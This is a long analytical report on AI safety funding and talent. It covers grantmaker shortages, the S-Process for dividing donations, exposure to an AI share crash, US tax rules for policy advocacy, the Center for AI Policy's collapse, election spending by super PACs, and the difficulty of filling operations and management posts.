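A shortage of grantmakers hurts small applicants most. BlueDot's "rapid grants" average about $3,000, so someone with $30 million to give away in a year would have to approve 10,000 of them, but could give the same amount to a large research group in one grant. Much non-technical work, such as a university group or a new policy newsletter, needs only a small grant, so a busy grantmaker has good reason to put off these applications.

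Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient, has said something similar about his employer. In a passage that Zurek quotes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, he tells readers that when Coefficient isn't doing something they wish it would, the likely reason is that "we don't have enough capacity to think about it much". Mendel is well placed to know, but Zurek warns that Coefficient grantmakers wrote much of the published evidence on this question.

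Hiring more grantmakers is slow because few people have all the skills the job needs. A good grantmaker knows the field, has a wide network and can quickly spot the flaw in a proposal, which usually takes years of experience. But senior people with that experience could also be running a research team or a policy institute. A governance grantmaker told Zurek that taking them out of their jobs often does more harm than good, and that experienced outsiders do not always do well as grantmakers either. Funders therefore tend to hire young people who share their aims and wait for them to learn. Hazell, for example, joined Coefficient soon after graduate school.

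Teams can grow quickly for a while. Longview grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical team tripled over the same period. Zurek guesses that growing any faster would lower quality, though no foundation has said so.

On 15 October 2026, however, Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis had none on 1 November either, although all four accepted general expressions of interest. This is odd if a shortage of grantmakers is holding the field back. The foundations may have just hired people and be busy training them, in which case the limit is the trainers' time. Or they may think another grantmaker is worth a little less than their staff's posts suggest. Someone hoping to enter grantmaking that autumn would have had a better chance at the OpenAI Foundation, which was hiring for 15 roles, two of them in AI resilience.

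### Are there enough good projects?

More grantmakers would help only if they had good proposals to fund. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Coefficient when it was still called Open Philanthropy, agreed in a forum comment that a lack of staff had limited its grants. But he said that when his team looked for what it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

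Two funding rounds in 2026 suggest instead that money is short. Grantmaking.ai, a new project hosted by Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received an average of about $30,000. If the reviewers' endorsements are a fair guide, nearly two-thirds of the worthwhile projects lacked only money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main round, but its evaluators recommended $63 million. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he would happily have seen his choices get "vastly more".

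These results are compatible with Favaloro's, since he was looking for technical projects and the later rounds were open to all kinds. Applicants also had more time to prepare. An evaluator's approval shows only that a proposal looked good, and neither round's projects have had time to produce results. Anton Leicht argues in *The Flood* (2026) that Washington has too few safety organisations to spend the new money on political work without provoking a backlash.

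### Taking turns

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both divide money by a method called the S-Process, which is meant to solve two problems. New donors don't have time to assess hundreds of charities, and donors who like the same charity may each wait for another to fund it. *when you donate can matter more than where* calls the second problem "funder chicken".

Applicants to Lightcone Commons first answer four questions about the project, the people involved, the use of the money and the practical details. Evaluators then choose the applications they know enough to judge. For each one, an evaluator draws a marginal value curve, which shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve usually starts high, because the first $100,000 may keep a good project running, and falls as the most useful things are paid for. Each donor decides which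 evaluators to follow, or makes their own choices. A computer can then divide the money by having donors take turns, each giving the next portion to the project with the highest marginal value on their curves at that point.

Suppose two donors, Ana and Ben, each have $300,000 to give in $100,000 slices. The invented scores below are for the first, second and third slice that a project receives, whoever gives it.

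| Project | Ana's scores | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Policy institute | 10, 6, 2 | 9, 7, 3 |
| Training course | 8, 5, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Research group | 3, 2, 1 | 8, 4, 2 |

Ana goes first and gives to the policy institute, where the first slice is worth 10 to her. A second slice there is worth only 7 to Ben, so he gives to the research group, which is worth 8 to him. Ana then gives to the training course, her best remaining choice, also worth 8. Ben gives the institute its second slice. Ana's last slice goes to the course, where it is worth 5 to her, and Ben's goes to the research group, where it is worth 4 to him. Each project ends up with $200,000. Ana and Ben have split the cost of the institute, which they both like, and each has paid alone for a project the other doesn't value much.

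A donor could cheat by giving a low score to a project that others seem certain to support. Mowshowitz admits that such tricks are possible but thinks other participants would notice them. More seriously, the result can be no better than the curves, which take time to draw. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, each evaluator was supposed to spend about 30 hours, and more than 200 applications remained even after a first screening, which left about nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz, who already knew many of the applicants, again felt "starved for time".

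Lightcone Commons tries to fix this by paying evaluators and letting them ignore applications outside their area. It adds a 5 percent fee to grants, and evaluators receive 2 of those 5 percentage points. At the full fee, the $45 million it expects to grant in its first round would pay the 15 evaluators about $60,000 each on average, though large donors get a discount. Every evaluator might still pass over an unusual project. The platform makes better use of experienced people's spare time, but it has not yet added many new evaluators. Many of the 15, including Mowshowitz and Lightcone's founder, Oliver Habryka, already worked on the earlier funds.

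The platform's first round grew quickly, from an expected $15 million to $25 million at launch to about $45 million. Recommendations were due around 23 October. By 1 November the platform had not published a list of grants, although one recipient had announced an award of $275,000.

Other attempts to work around the shortage are smaller. Manifund gives individual experts a budget to award as they choose, but according to its page *Where regrantors give*, 22 of them have distributed only $5.1 million. The blogger Scott Alexander hopes to automate some of the judging. In October, he asked readers of *Open Thread 456* (2026) to assign values to about 80 possible achievements in AI safety so that he could model how people weigh them.

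### If AI shares fall

Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) for a strategy meeting in October 2026 and published it a week after Anthropic went public. He first asks how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading companies are to lose most of their value or revenue, say 80 percent, within two years. He then asks how exposed AI safety funding is to such a fall.

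One of the roughly five people who commented on his draft said that Claude had put the chance of such a crash at 10 percent, and that their own guess would be higher. These are loose guesses, but there had already been some warning in the markets. In July, AI and chip stocks fell sharply, and Situational Awareness, an investment fund run by a former OpenAI researcher, had to sell its public shares because it had borrowed to buy them (Newcomer, *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness Is a Warning Sign*, 2026). Its holdings had dropped by around 30 percent, far less than Chen's 80 percent. There was another steep fall in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026).

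An 80 percent fall would reduce the Anthropic founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. Employees' shares and the OpenAI Foundation's stake would shrink in the same way. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed too. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025, which stops them from profiting personally but doesn't necessarily make their giving safer. When FTX collapsed in 2022, Open Philanthropy could keep making grants because its money came from elsewhere. This time, most large funders might have to cut back in the same month.

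The budget for AI safety could collapse while AI systems keep improving. This might happen if shares fell because competition drove down prices or, in an example of Chen's, because a government shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival. One of Chen's commenters suggested that a fall in shares might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had slowed down. That is a fair point if shares fall because the technology has stalled.

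The danger is greater for a charity than for its donors. A 10 percent chance of losing 80 percent of their value lowers the expected value of a donor's shares by only 8 percent, but a policy institute that has hired 20 people on the promise of next year's grant could lose all of them at once. It can protect itself by asking for several years' funding in advance, or by keeping a large reserve and hiring more slowly.

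## Is policy and advocacy work short of money?

Policy groups rely on the same few donors as the rest of AI safety, but tax law also makes it harder for many of them to raise money. In the United States, a donor can often deduct a gift that funds a study of AI regulation, but not one that funds a campaign to pass a bill based on that study. A research institute may therefore have plenty of money while an advocacy group with similar aims is running out.

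Donors can fund four kinds of work to influence AI policy. Policy researchers might study whether AI companies should face mandatory outside audits. Lobbyists then ask legislators and their staff to support a bill requiring audits. Public campaigners try to get voters to care about the issue, and electoral spending helps candidates who favour the bill or hurts those who oppose it.

### Which money can pay for what

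| Legal form in the US | What it may pay for | Are gifts deductible? | Limit on one person's gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Research, education and a limited amount of lobbying | Yes | None |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | Unlimited lobbying and some election spending | No | None |
| Super PAC, a type of political action committee | Election advertising made independently of candidates | No | None |
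| Candidate's campaign | The candidate's own campaign costs | No | $3,500 per election in 2026 |

The first two names come from sections of the tax code. A charity can choose a test under which it may spend on lobbying 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its budget, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. With a budget of $1.6 million, it could spend $230,000. A charity may not support or oppose any candidate.

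Charities may run public campaigns that teach people about AI, but asking people to call their senator about a particular bill counts as lobbying. Donors can therefore fund general public information more easily than lobbying. For example, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit close to the AI safety movement, plans to spend $10 million on coverage of AI by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*.

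A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but it can't easily raise money from the usual charitable sources. Private foundations pay a penalty tax on grants earmarked for lobbying. Many people also keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, accounts that give them a tax deduction when they pay in and let them choose charities later. Those accounts usually can't give to a 501(c)(4), and neither can many employers' donation-matching schemes. An Anthropic employee who has already put shares into such an account may therefore have millions to give away but be unable to use that money to hire a lobbyist.

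### Why rich donors leave gaps

Because gifts to candidates are capped, a large donor is no more useful to a campaign than a moderately well-off one. One person can give a candidate up to $7,000 across the primary and general elections, so a campaign that wants $1 million needs at least 143 donors. In September 2026 Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that billionaires were covering most of the obvious causes in AI safety. But he thought some candidates and partisan groups still needed small donors, because they could not take certain kinds of institutional money.

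Some donors also avoid work that they could legally fund. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, told Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, described this around the end of 2024 in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He said that his team recommended groups doing this advocacy to other donors, and that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for them. He thought the shortage was of good projects rather than money, since years of searching had turned up only a few that met his team's standard.

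A critic replied that funders were partly responsible for the lack of projects. People who expect the largest donor to turn them down have less reason to start an organisation, and Muehlhauser's team may not have known many of the people who could run a good one. Both explanations may be right, in which case funders would have to keep an offer of money open for some time before people trusted it enough to leave their jobs.

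It is hard to say how much of the field's money goes to advocacy. The forum post *Stop donating to AI safety research* counted only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient made from its AI fund in 2025. A commenter named five more, all above $1 million, and the author admitted that searching Coefficient's database for the word "policy" was not very robust. But the author was mainly looking for 501(c)(4) groups, and thought all five missing grants had gone to charities. The database contains one large grant to a 501(c)(4), $3 million in 2024 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington.

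A broader estimate, made in 2025 by a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, put direct advocacy's share of AI safety funding between 1 and 15 percent, with 90 percent confidence. The best guess, from someone who knew the funders, was 2.5 percent. That would be about $14 million, using Manifund's total for 2025. The range is wide because donors often keep political grants private, and the estimate leaves out most of the election money that arrived in 2026.

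### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for binding rules on the most advanced AI systems. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023. Its model bill, first published in April 2024, would have required private safety audits and set up a small federal office to check them. The office could have stopped a company from releasing a system if the audit didn't satisfy it.

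CAIP never had more than ten full-time employees. By May 2025 it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, run 20 events and publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, says that three offices also accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. He would not name the offices, because doing so would break Washington norms, and none of the three bills passed. Outsiders can therefore confirm little beyond CAIP's level of activity.

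The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) called itself funding-constrained in its launch announcement. By 2024, recruiting had become harder than raising money. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour call, and Green-Lowe found that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours, while raising a year's salary for them took one. But in 2025 CAIP's income fell by more than half. In May it had $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month.

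Green-Lowe had asked Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others to fund the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), but all declined. Some said they had better opportunities or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money. CAIP laid off most of its staff in June. It says on its website that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000 in total.

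The former employee at first blamed CAIP's shortage of money on funders' attitude to advocacy, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funding world. By this account, CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in roles that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff had also disagreed about its direction, and two of the founding team had left early. If this is right, a shortage of suitable people in 2024 contributed to CAIP's lack of money in 2025.

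An outside donor could not easily have worked this out at the time. One commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal warned that when every major funder has turned a group down, the funders may know something they have good reason not to publish. Another reader of the appeal decided that CAIP was probably the best available use of extra money and gave $10,000. The commenter's caution seems sensible to donors who follow others' lead, but it can also lead every other funder to repeat one early rejection, especially when funders rely on what they have heard from one another.

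### Do funders need political experience?

Green-Lowe makes a more general complaint in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts. He estimates that AI governance work in the United States employs three researchers for every advocate, and thinks the ratio should be reversed. As evidence, he lists eleven policies that researchers have proposed but nobody has drafted in detail or championed in Congress. He also notes that Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, compared with CAIP's $1.6 million a year.

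He suspects that funders prefer research because most of them used to be researchers. To check, he read the public biographies of grantmakers at five large AI safety funders. He found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15 percent of one, which gave a total of about five political experts. A similar calculation gave 19 researchers, almost four for every political expert.

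The weights are arbitrary, but changing them does not remove the imbalance. The ratio falls to about two to one if all five borderline people count as political experts, and rises to nearly nine to one if they all count as researchers. The count could also be wrong because biographies leave things out and some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators are anonymous. Green-Lowe was also assessing funders that had just rejected him.

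The count is weaker evidence about why funders made their choices. Grantmakers with research backgrounds may favour research, as Green-Lowe says, but a foundation with good reasons to fund research would also hire people who understood it. Green-Lowe sent a draft to all five funders a week before publishing it. Several corrected factual errors, but he did not think any of them had answered his main criticism.

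One commenter defended the funders, pointing out that Open Philanthropy had helped set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and often talked to people with policy experience. The commenter added that its relevant teams had only about ten people, who already needed so many other skills that also requiring years of political experience would make hiring extremely hard. Green-Lowe replied that think-tank researchers know about policies but not necessarily how to persuade politicians. He also worried that the people Open Philanthropy consulted were often young and in their first Washington jobs.

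Another possible defence is that experience in policy may not teach people much, because they rarely find out whether they were right. Green-Lowe's own argument gives this some support. He writes that funders cannot rely on results to correct their mistakes, because by the time anyone knows whether AI governance has prevented a catastrophe, it will be too late to change course. The same must be true of advocates, so someone who has spent ten years lobbying for safety laws might be no better than a newcomer at predicting which law will matter.

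But lobbyists do get quick feedback on smaller questions, such as whether an office invites them back or a bill gains another sponsor. Green-Lowe suggests that funders track signs like these. Someone with long experience in Congress should therefore be better at spotting an applicant who doesn't know how to approach a committee, even if they can't tell whether the applicant is promoting the right bill. That seems a good reason to include such a person on a grantmaking team, but not to give them the final decision.

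Funders also worry that advocacy can do harm. A poor research grant usually just wastes money, but a clumsy campaign may turn one party against AI safety or help pass a bad law that lasts for decades. The former CAIP employee accepts that this justifies a higher standard for advocacy than for research, but thinks funders have set it too high, since AI will become a political issue whatever they do.

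Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after deciding not to fund CAIP, and Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist that June. Green-Lowe thought these changes were too small and came too late for a field that had been on front pages since 2023.

### Too much money for too few groups

By July 2026, Anton Leicht was worried about the opposite problem. In *The Flood*, he predicts that employees of AI companies will soon have a lot of money to spend on politics but few places to send it. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and even fewer have a well-regarded super PAC and good contacts in Congress. He also thinks that most of them have bet on the same tactics.

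His main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in June. It would have created a federal version of the strictest state laws on advanced AI and given more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan.

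Leicht gives two reasons for this. The groups thought that public concern was growing and that they could get a better deal by waiting. They had also formed an alliance with unions, child-safety campaigners and populists to protect state laws, and most of these allies would never trade those laws for narrow safety rules. He calls both choices reasonable but fears that politicians who see what happened to Trahan will be less willing to propose a compromise.

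More money would make this worse if it all went to the same groups. They would become more influential, and donors who preferred another approach would have to support them or keep their money. Heavy spending by a few visible organisations could also unite opponents against them. Leicht notes that industry spending had already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. He wants donors to help create more advocacy groups and PACs, with different views and connections to both parties.

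This differs from Green-Lowe's complaint more in timing than in substance. Green-Lowe wanted funders to support more advocates in 2025, and Leicht thinks that by 2026 donors had too few organisations to choose from. If CAIP had survived, they would have had one more. Leicht's case depends partly on his view of the Trahan-Obernolte draft, which he admits he liked. A donor who thought it a bad deal might be glad that the safety groups had acted together, but might still want a second organisation in case the first turned out to be wrong.

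### What the election money shows

Electoral spending is the best test of Leicht's argument so far, because its funding grew very quickly. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs and 501(c)(4)s that opposes strict AI regulation. One of its PACs focuses on Democrats and another on Republicans, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. The network's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had worked on the state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

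The cryptocurrency industry used the same strategy in 2024. Such groups run advertisements for or against a candidate to show other politicians the consequences of taking the wrong side. They don't need to change voters' minds about AI, as danieleth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*.

On the safety side, the main network is Public First Action, a bipartisan 501(c)(4) with several PACs. It had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million and, according to someone familiar with the matter, nothing since, so about three-quarters of the money must have come from others. A 501(c)(4) does not have to publish its donors' names, so the public can't tell how many other donors there were. Transformer's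 *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the network for this secrecy and points out that its chief opponent's backers are better known.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Against strict AI regulation | For AI safeguards |
| Funding announced | More than $100m at launch, August 2025 | More than $80m raised by 30 June 2026 |
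| Latest detail | $25m raised in the first quarter of 2026, about $51m in hand | $20m raised in ten days in June 2026 |
| Known large donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |

The Leading the Future figures for early 2026 come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). All $25 million came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, and the network passed $13 million to affiliated groups in the same quarter. These sums cover different dates and leave out the final months before the vote, when campaigns usually buy most of their advertising, so none of them is a total for the election.

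Even so, they suggest that electoral work on AI safety was no longer short of money in the way CAIP had been. Public First Action raised as much in ten days as CAIP would have spent in twelve years. Leicht also seems to be right about concentration, since one network received several times the estimate for all direct advocacy in 2025.

Leicht's claim that existing groups cannot absorb the money is weaker for elections than for lobbying. A super PAC can spend another $10 million on television advertisements without hiring many people. To spend as much, a lobbying group paying $200,000 for each experienced lobbyist would have to find 50 of them (CAIP had two), then wait for each to build relationships in Congress. However, Leicht mainly worries about what the money does to politics, and a group can buy a lot of advertising without spending its money wisely.

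Some evidence suggests that big spending provokes opponents. Public First Action's organisers said that its June surge in donations reflected growing anger at the industry's super PACs. Fundraisers have a reason to describe their donors this way, but the timing is consistent with their account. Safety groups could provoke industry donors in the same way. Neither side's fundraising shows whether the advertisements changed how any legislator voted.

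### Who can do the jobs?

An organization with money can buy advertising faster than it can find or train people who know how Congress works. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for AI governance and policy roles, and guessed that they have a few hundred graduates a year. Most received plenty of applications, but at least a few admitted fewer people than they had room for. Zurek takes this as a possible sign that too few applicants met the basic requirements, though selection may also have been too strict.

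Job requirements also limit who can apply. Someone working on US policy usually has to live in or near Washington, and an EU policy specialist will probably need to be in Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree. A French engineer who has just finished a fellowship in London might therefore be an excellent candidate in Brussels but ineligible for many posts in Washington. The total number of fellowship graduates is a poor guide to how many people can apply for a particular vacancy.

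Employers seem to want two kinds of people most. The first combines technical knowledge with policy skills, and can, for example, explain to a regulator how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The second is an experienced political operator who knows which committee matters and whom to call. The evidence for both is recent but unpublished. The most thorough public survey of governance hiring dates from 2023, when employers mainly wanted researchers who could develop their own agenda. Zurek is less certain about governance than about any other part of the field.

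Fellowships produce few political operators. The former CAIP employee knew of more than ten programmes for researchers and none that led directly into advocacy. Most advocates in AI safety already had at least ten years' experience, so new graduates had few ways to enter the field. Open Philanthropy was apparently willing to consider funding an organisation that would train new advocates.

CAIP's hiring suggests that a group with enough money can recruit operators from outside the field. Its government relations team had three people who had each spent at least a decade on Capitol Hill and had previously worked on subjects such as transport and telecommunications. They accepted less than the market rate, but when CAIP offered even lower salaries in 2024, the applicants had what Green-Lowe considered serious and obvious problems. More money would have brought this employer better candidates,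 at least up to a point. One organisation's experience is weak evidence, but hardly any other employer has published details of its pay and applicants.

A lobbying group may be short of political operators partly because it lacks the money to hire them. This is less true of technical-policy specialists, because they are also rare outside the field and AI companies can pay them much more. A university student would need years to become either.

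### Policy work outside the United States

Funding can also be available before there are enough people and projects to use it. In the autumn of 2026, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic offered $10 million for policy work in countries such as Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea. These "middle powers" are unlikely to build the most advanced AI systems first, but some make essential parts for AI chips, and others could help check whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement.

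Astralis Foundation wanted projects that would help governments see what was at stake, gain influence over AI development and use that influence to make AI safer. It was also willing to pay to grow the field, which suggests it did not expect to find enough established groups. The money could support anything from a handful of institutes to about a hundred small projects. The first application was supposed to take less than an hour, so a researcher with an idea but no fundraising staff could apply.

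Leicht is one of the call's six advisers, so its design isn't independent support for his view that the field needs more variety. The applications would be more informative. If most of the good proposals came from new groups, that would suggest people had been waiting for money. If the funders struggled to spend $10 million across a dozen rich countries, policy work there would be short of people. Applications closed on 23 October, and the last decisions were due by mid-December.

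## Why are operations, management and field-building posts hard to fill when hundreds apply?

According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, once received thousands of applications for a single round of its fellowship, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Other AI safety organisations report similar trouble finding chiefs of staff, heads of operations and programme managers. Employers tend to conclude that the field lacks suitable people, though many of the applicants they reject blame a shortage of jobs.

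### What employers say they need

For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations whom they expected to hire, how people could prepare for those jobs and which qualities were hardest to find. The leaders had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field. Hundreds of millions of people speak Mandarin, so the shortage was presumably of speakers who also understood AI safety. Several leaders thought that one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course or fellowship could be enough to get hired outside technical research. 80,000 Hours sent the results to job-hunters in a newsletter but didn't report how many leaders gave each answer, what they paid or how long they had been searching.

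80,000 Hours' later career review on scaling organisations cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. Both found that organisations had the most difficulty filling senior management and operations posts. The 80,000 Hours survey may be the survey of 38 leaders, in which case only the grantmaker's adds new evidence.

Interviews suggest some reasons. In late 2025, MATS Research spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. It found that organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, and that even those with money to hire took only candidates who could work with little help. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers in research, policy and communications described a similar ideal candidate, who can lead work independently and cares deeply about AI risk.

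In 2026, two experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field asked about 20 organisations how they found and judged candidates for non-research jobs and which posts were hardest to fill. Their first published findings drew on seven interviews, mainly with governance and field-building groups, and one written answer. All but one participant said or implied that they hired mostly through personal connections. Several described a lack of senior people who knew how other sectors worked. But the leader of a small research organisation said that operations hiring was not among its main problems, because a referral had recently filled its vacancy.

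These accounts mostly agree that experienced people are scarce, but they aren't independent. MATS and BlueDot train candidates, 80,000 Hours advises them, and the two interviewers began with the idea of starting a fellowship for generalists, as people in non-research jobs are often called in the field. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek thanks both interviewers and Ryan Kidd of MATS for comments, and warns that most of the review relies heavily on what Kidd and MATS have published. Zurek had also been involved in the field for only four months. Several of these reports may therefore repeat complaints from the same few employers.

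### Who gets the training

These posts are hard to fill partly because the field mostly trains researchers. According to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (Topaz, 2026), about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programmes for other kinds of work would train around 300, or 11 to 13 percent of the combined total.

Job advertisements are much less tilted towards research than training places are. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) sorts three years of vacancies from the 80,000 Hours job board by the main skills each required. About 29 percent called for operations or management. This figure is somewhat too high, because the operations label also covered strategy until mid-2024, but it is still more than twice the share of training places that go to all non-research work combined. Among 349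 leadership posts, 52 percent called for management and only 9 percent for research.

Besides gaining knowledge, a newcomer on a fellowship spends months working with people employers trust, and may leave with a reference from one of them. MATS Research found that employers learned more from such a reference, or from having worked with the candidate directly, than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

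Someone who would make a good programme manager has trouble getting that reference, because most fellowships select for research skills. Without it, a newcomer gives employers little reason to trust them with a job that everyone else's work depends on. They therefore can't get experience in the field, and the next employer will turn them down for the same reason. Their best chance is to know someone who is hiring.

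Some potential managers win places on fellowships but then become researchers. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, runs the Pathfinder Fellowship for their organisers, who have already practised recruiting, teaching and running events. Most have gone on to research. Zurek points out that many of them study computer science and that technical jobs usually pay more. Research also brings more recognition, since a published paper is easier to show to a future employer than a well-run event.

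In 2026, Kairos and Constellation set up the Generator Residency to give 15 to 30 people three months of practice in non-research work. Topaz's post about the shortage also announced this residency, so it was partly an advertisement. A programme like this may produce good junior programme managers, but it can't give a recent graduate the experience of a chief operating officer who has taken an organisation from 30 staff to 100.

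### Experience and commitment in one person

Senior posts are harder to fill because employers want candidates who have both long experience and commitment to the organisation's aims. According to Zurek, the market mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", where "aligned" means sharing the employer's aims.

Suppose 400 people apply to be head of operations. One in ten has run operations at a growing organisation, and one in ten knows AI safety well. If the two were unrelated, about four applicants would have both. The real number would probably be lower, because the people who know the field best tend to be young. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few dozen people worked on AI safety full time in 2017, so hardly anyone can have ten years' experience in it. If the few who remain live in the wrong country or want a higher salary, the employer may hire nobody even if it assessed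 every applicant correctly.

Hard ops jobs are the easiest of these to fill, since an accountant can prepare accounts without a view on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Apollo Research, a London group that studies deception by AI systems, hired its people and operations manager from outside the field. The manager had worked for a consultancy's technology arm, an online retailer and Singapore's public service, according to the event page *AI Safety Needs Generalists*.

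Soft ops is harder to hire for because it involves more judgement about the field. A programme manager may have to decide which applicants would make good researchers, and a chief of staff may have to answer on the director's behalf. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a budget that depends on how soon the organisation expects very powerful AI. It adds that people who share an organisation's aims tend to enjoy the work more, and that busy staff are reluctant to spend time teaching newcomers. Field-building is probably the hardest to hire for, because experience in other sectors rarely teaches someone which AI safety groups are doing useful work.

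Many employers therefore promote junior staff who already know the field. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. This can work well, but it has drawbacks. In the 2026 interviews, one participant described operations staff with no operations background who approached decisions as researchers would, and whose work needed correcting. Another described researchers who had become managers out of duty and were learning the job from courses and AI tools.

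The lack of managers also limits the number of junior jobs, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested in 2018. Hundreds of keen graduates can therefore be looking for work while management posts stay empty.

### "It's people"

Topaz draws the strongest conclusion: "Our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people." The post says that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety and general competence. Topaz and co-authors drew on two years of running programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

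The figure of zero to five comes from experience and anecdotes rather than a count of applications. It also depends on employers' standards, because requiring knowledge of AI safety rules out most outsiders, including any who could do the job after some training. The figure is consistent with a real shortage of people, but also with employers asking for too much or paying too little.

Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, objects that hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials do not look like a shortage. 80,000 Hours' job board manager replied that people with great credentials often lack the skills and knowledge of the field that a role requires. That may well be true, but an applicant who gets a one-line rejection can't tell whether they lacked a skill, described their skills badly or came a close second. Seven people in the 2026 interviews said that employers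 gave candidates too little feedback.

80,000 Hours has better evidence for a shortage. It reports that the small fraction of applicants who have what employers want tend to receive several offers, and that the second-best candidate is often much weaker than the best. If there were plenty of good candidates, employers would not compete so often for the same ones. But it does not say how many people receive several offers, or whether this is as common for programme managers as for researchers.

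Other employers seem to have plenty of choice. In a later round of the 2026 interviews, one hiring manager reported at least 20 candidates in each hiring round who seemed ready to advance. Another organisation received 670 applications for a single post managing special projects. Unless most of the 20 fail the later tests, a manager with 20 promising candidates and one vacancy is short of posts rather than people.

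### Are employers looking in the wrong way?

That later round of interviews included 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven organisation leaders or recruiters. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, government and communications. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. Most had contacted the interviewers after reading their first article, so people who moved easily were probably less likely to take part.

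Five of them complained that employers put whatever needed doing into one advertisement, so that a single post might combine several professions. Four said that the job titles didn't match those used elsewhere. An experienced product manager or communications director might not recognise a suitable vacancy, and one who did apply might look like a poor fit for half of it.

The selection process could be just as confusing. One senior professional applying to lead a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of written tests. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, but the final interviewer hadn't seen that work. One employer's test measured a different skill from the main one in the job description. These stories fit poor hiring better than a shortage of people, though they come from too few candidates to show how common such problems are.

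Employers have some good reasons to be selective. They receive many applications written with AI, and some applicants cannot discuss the experience on their own CVs. One organisation found that people with impressive operations records did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well. A bad hire also hurts a small organisation more than a large company. But an employer that believes dangerous AI may arrive within a few years should also consider what it loses by leaving a post empty for eight months.

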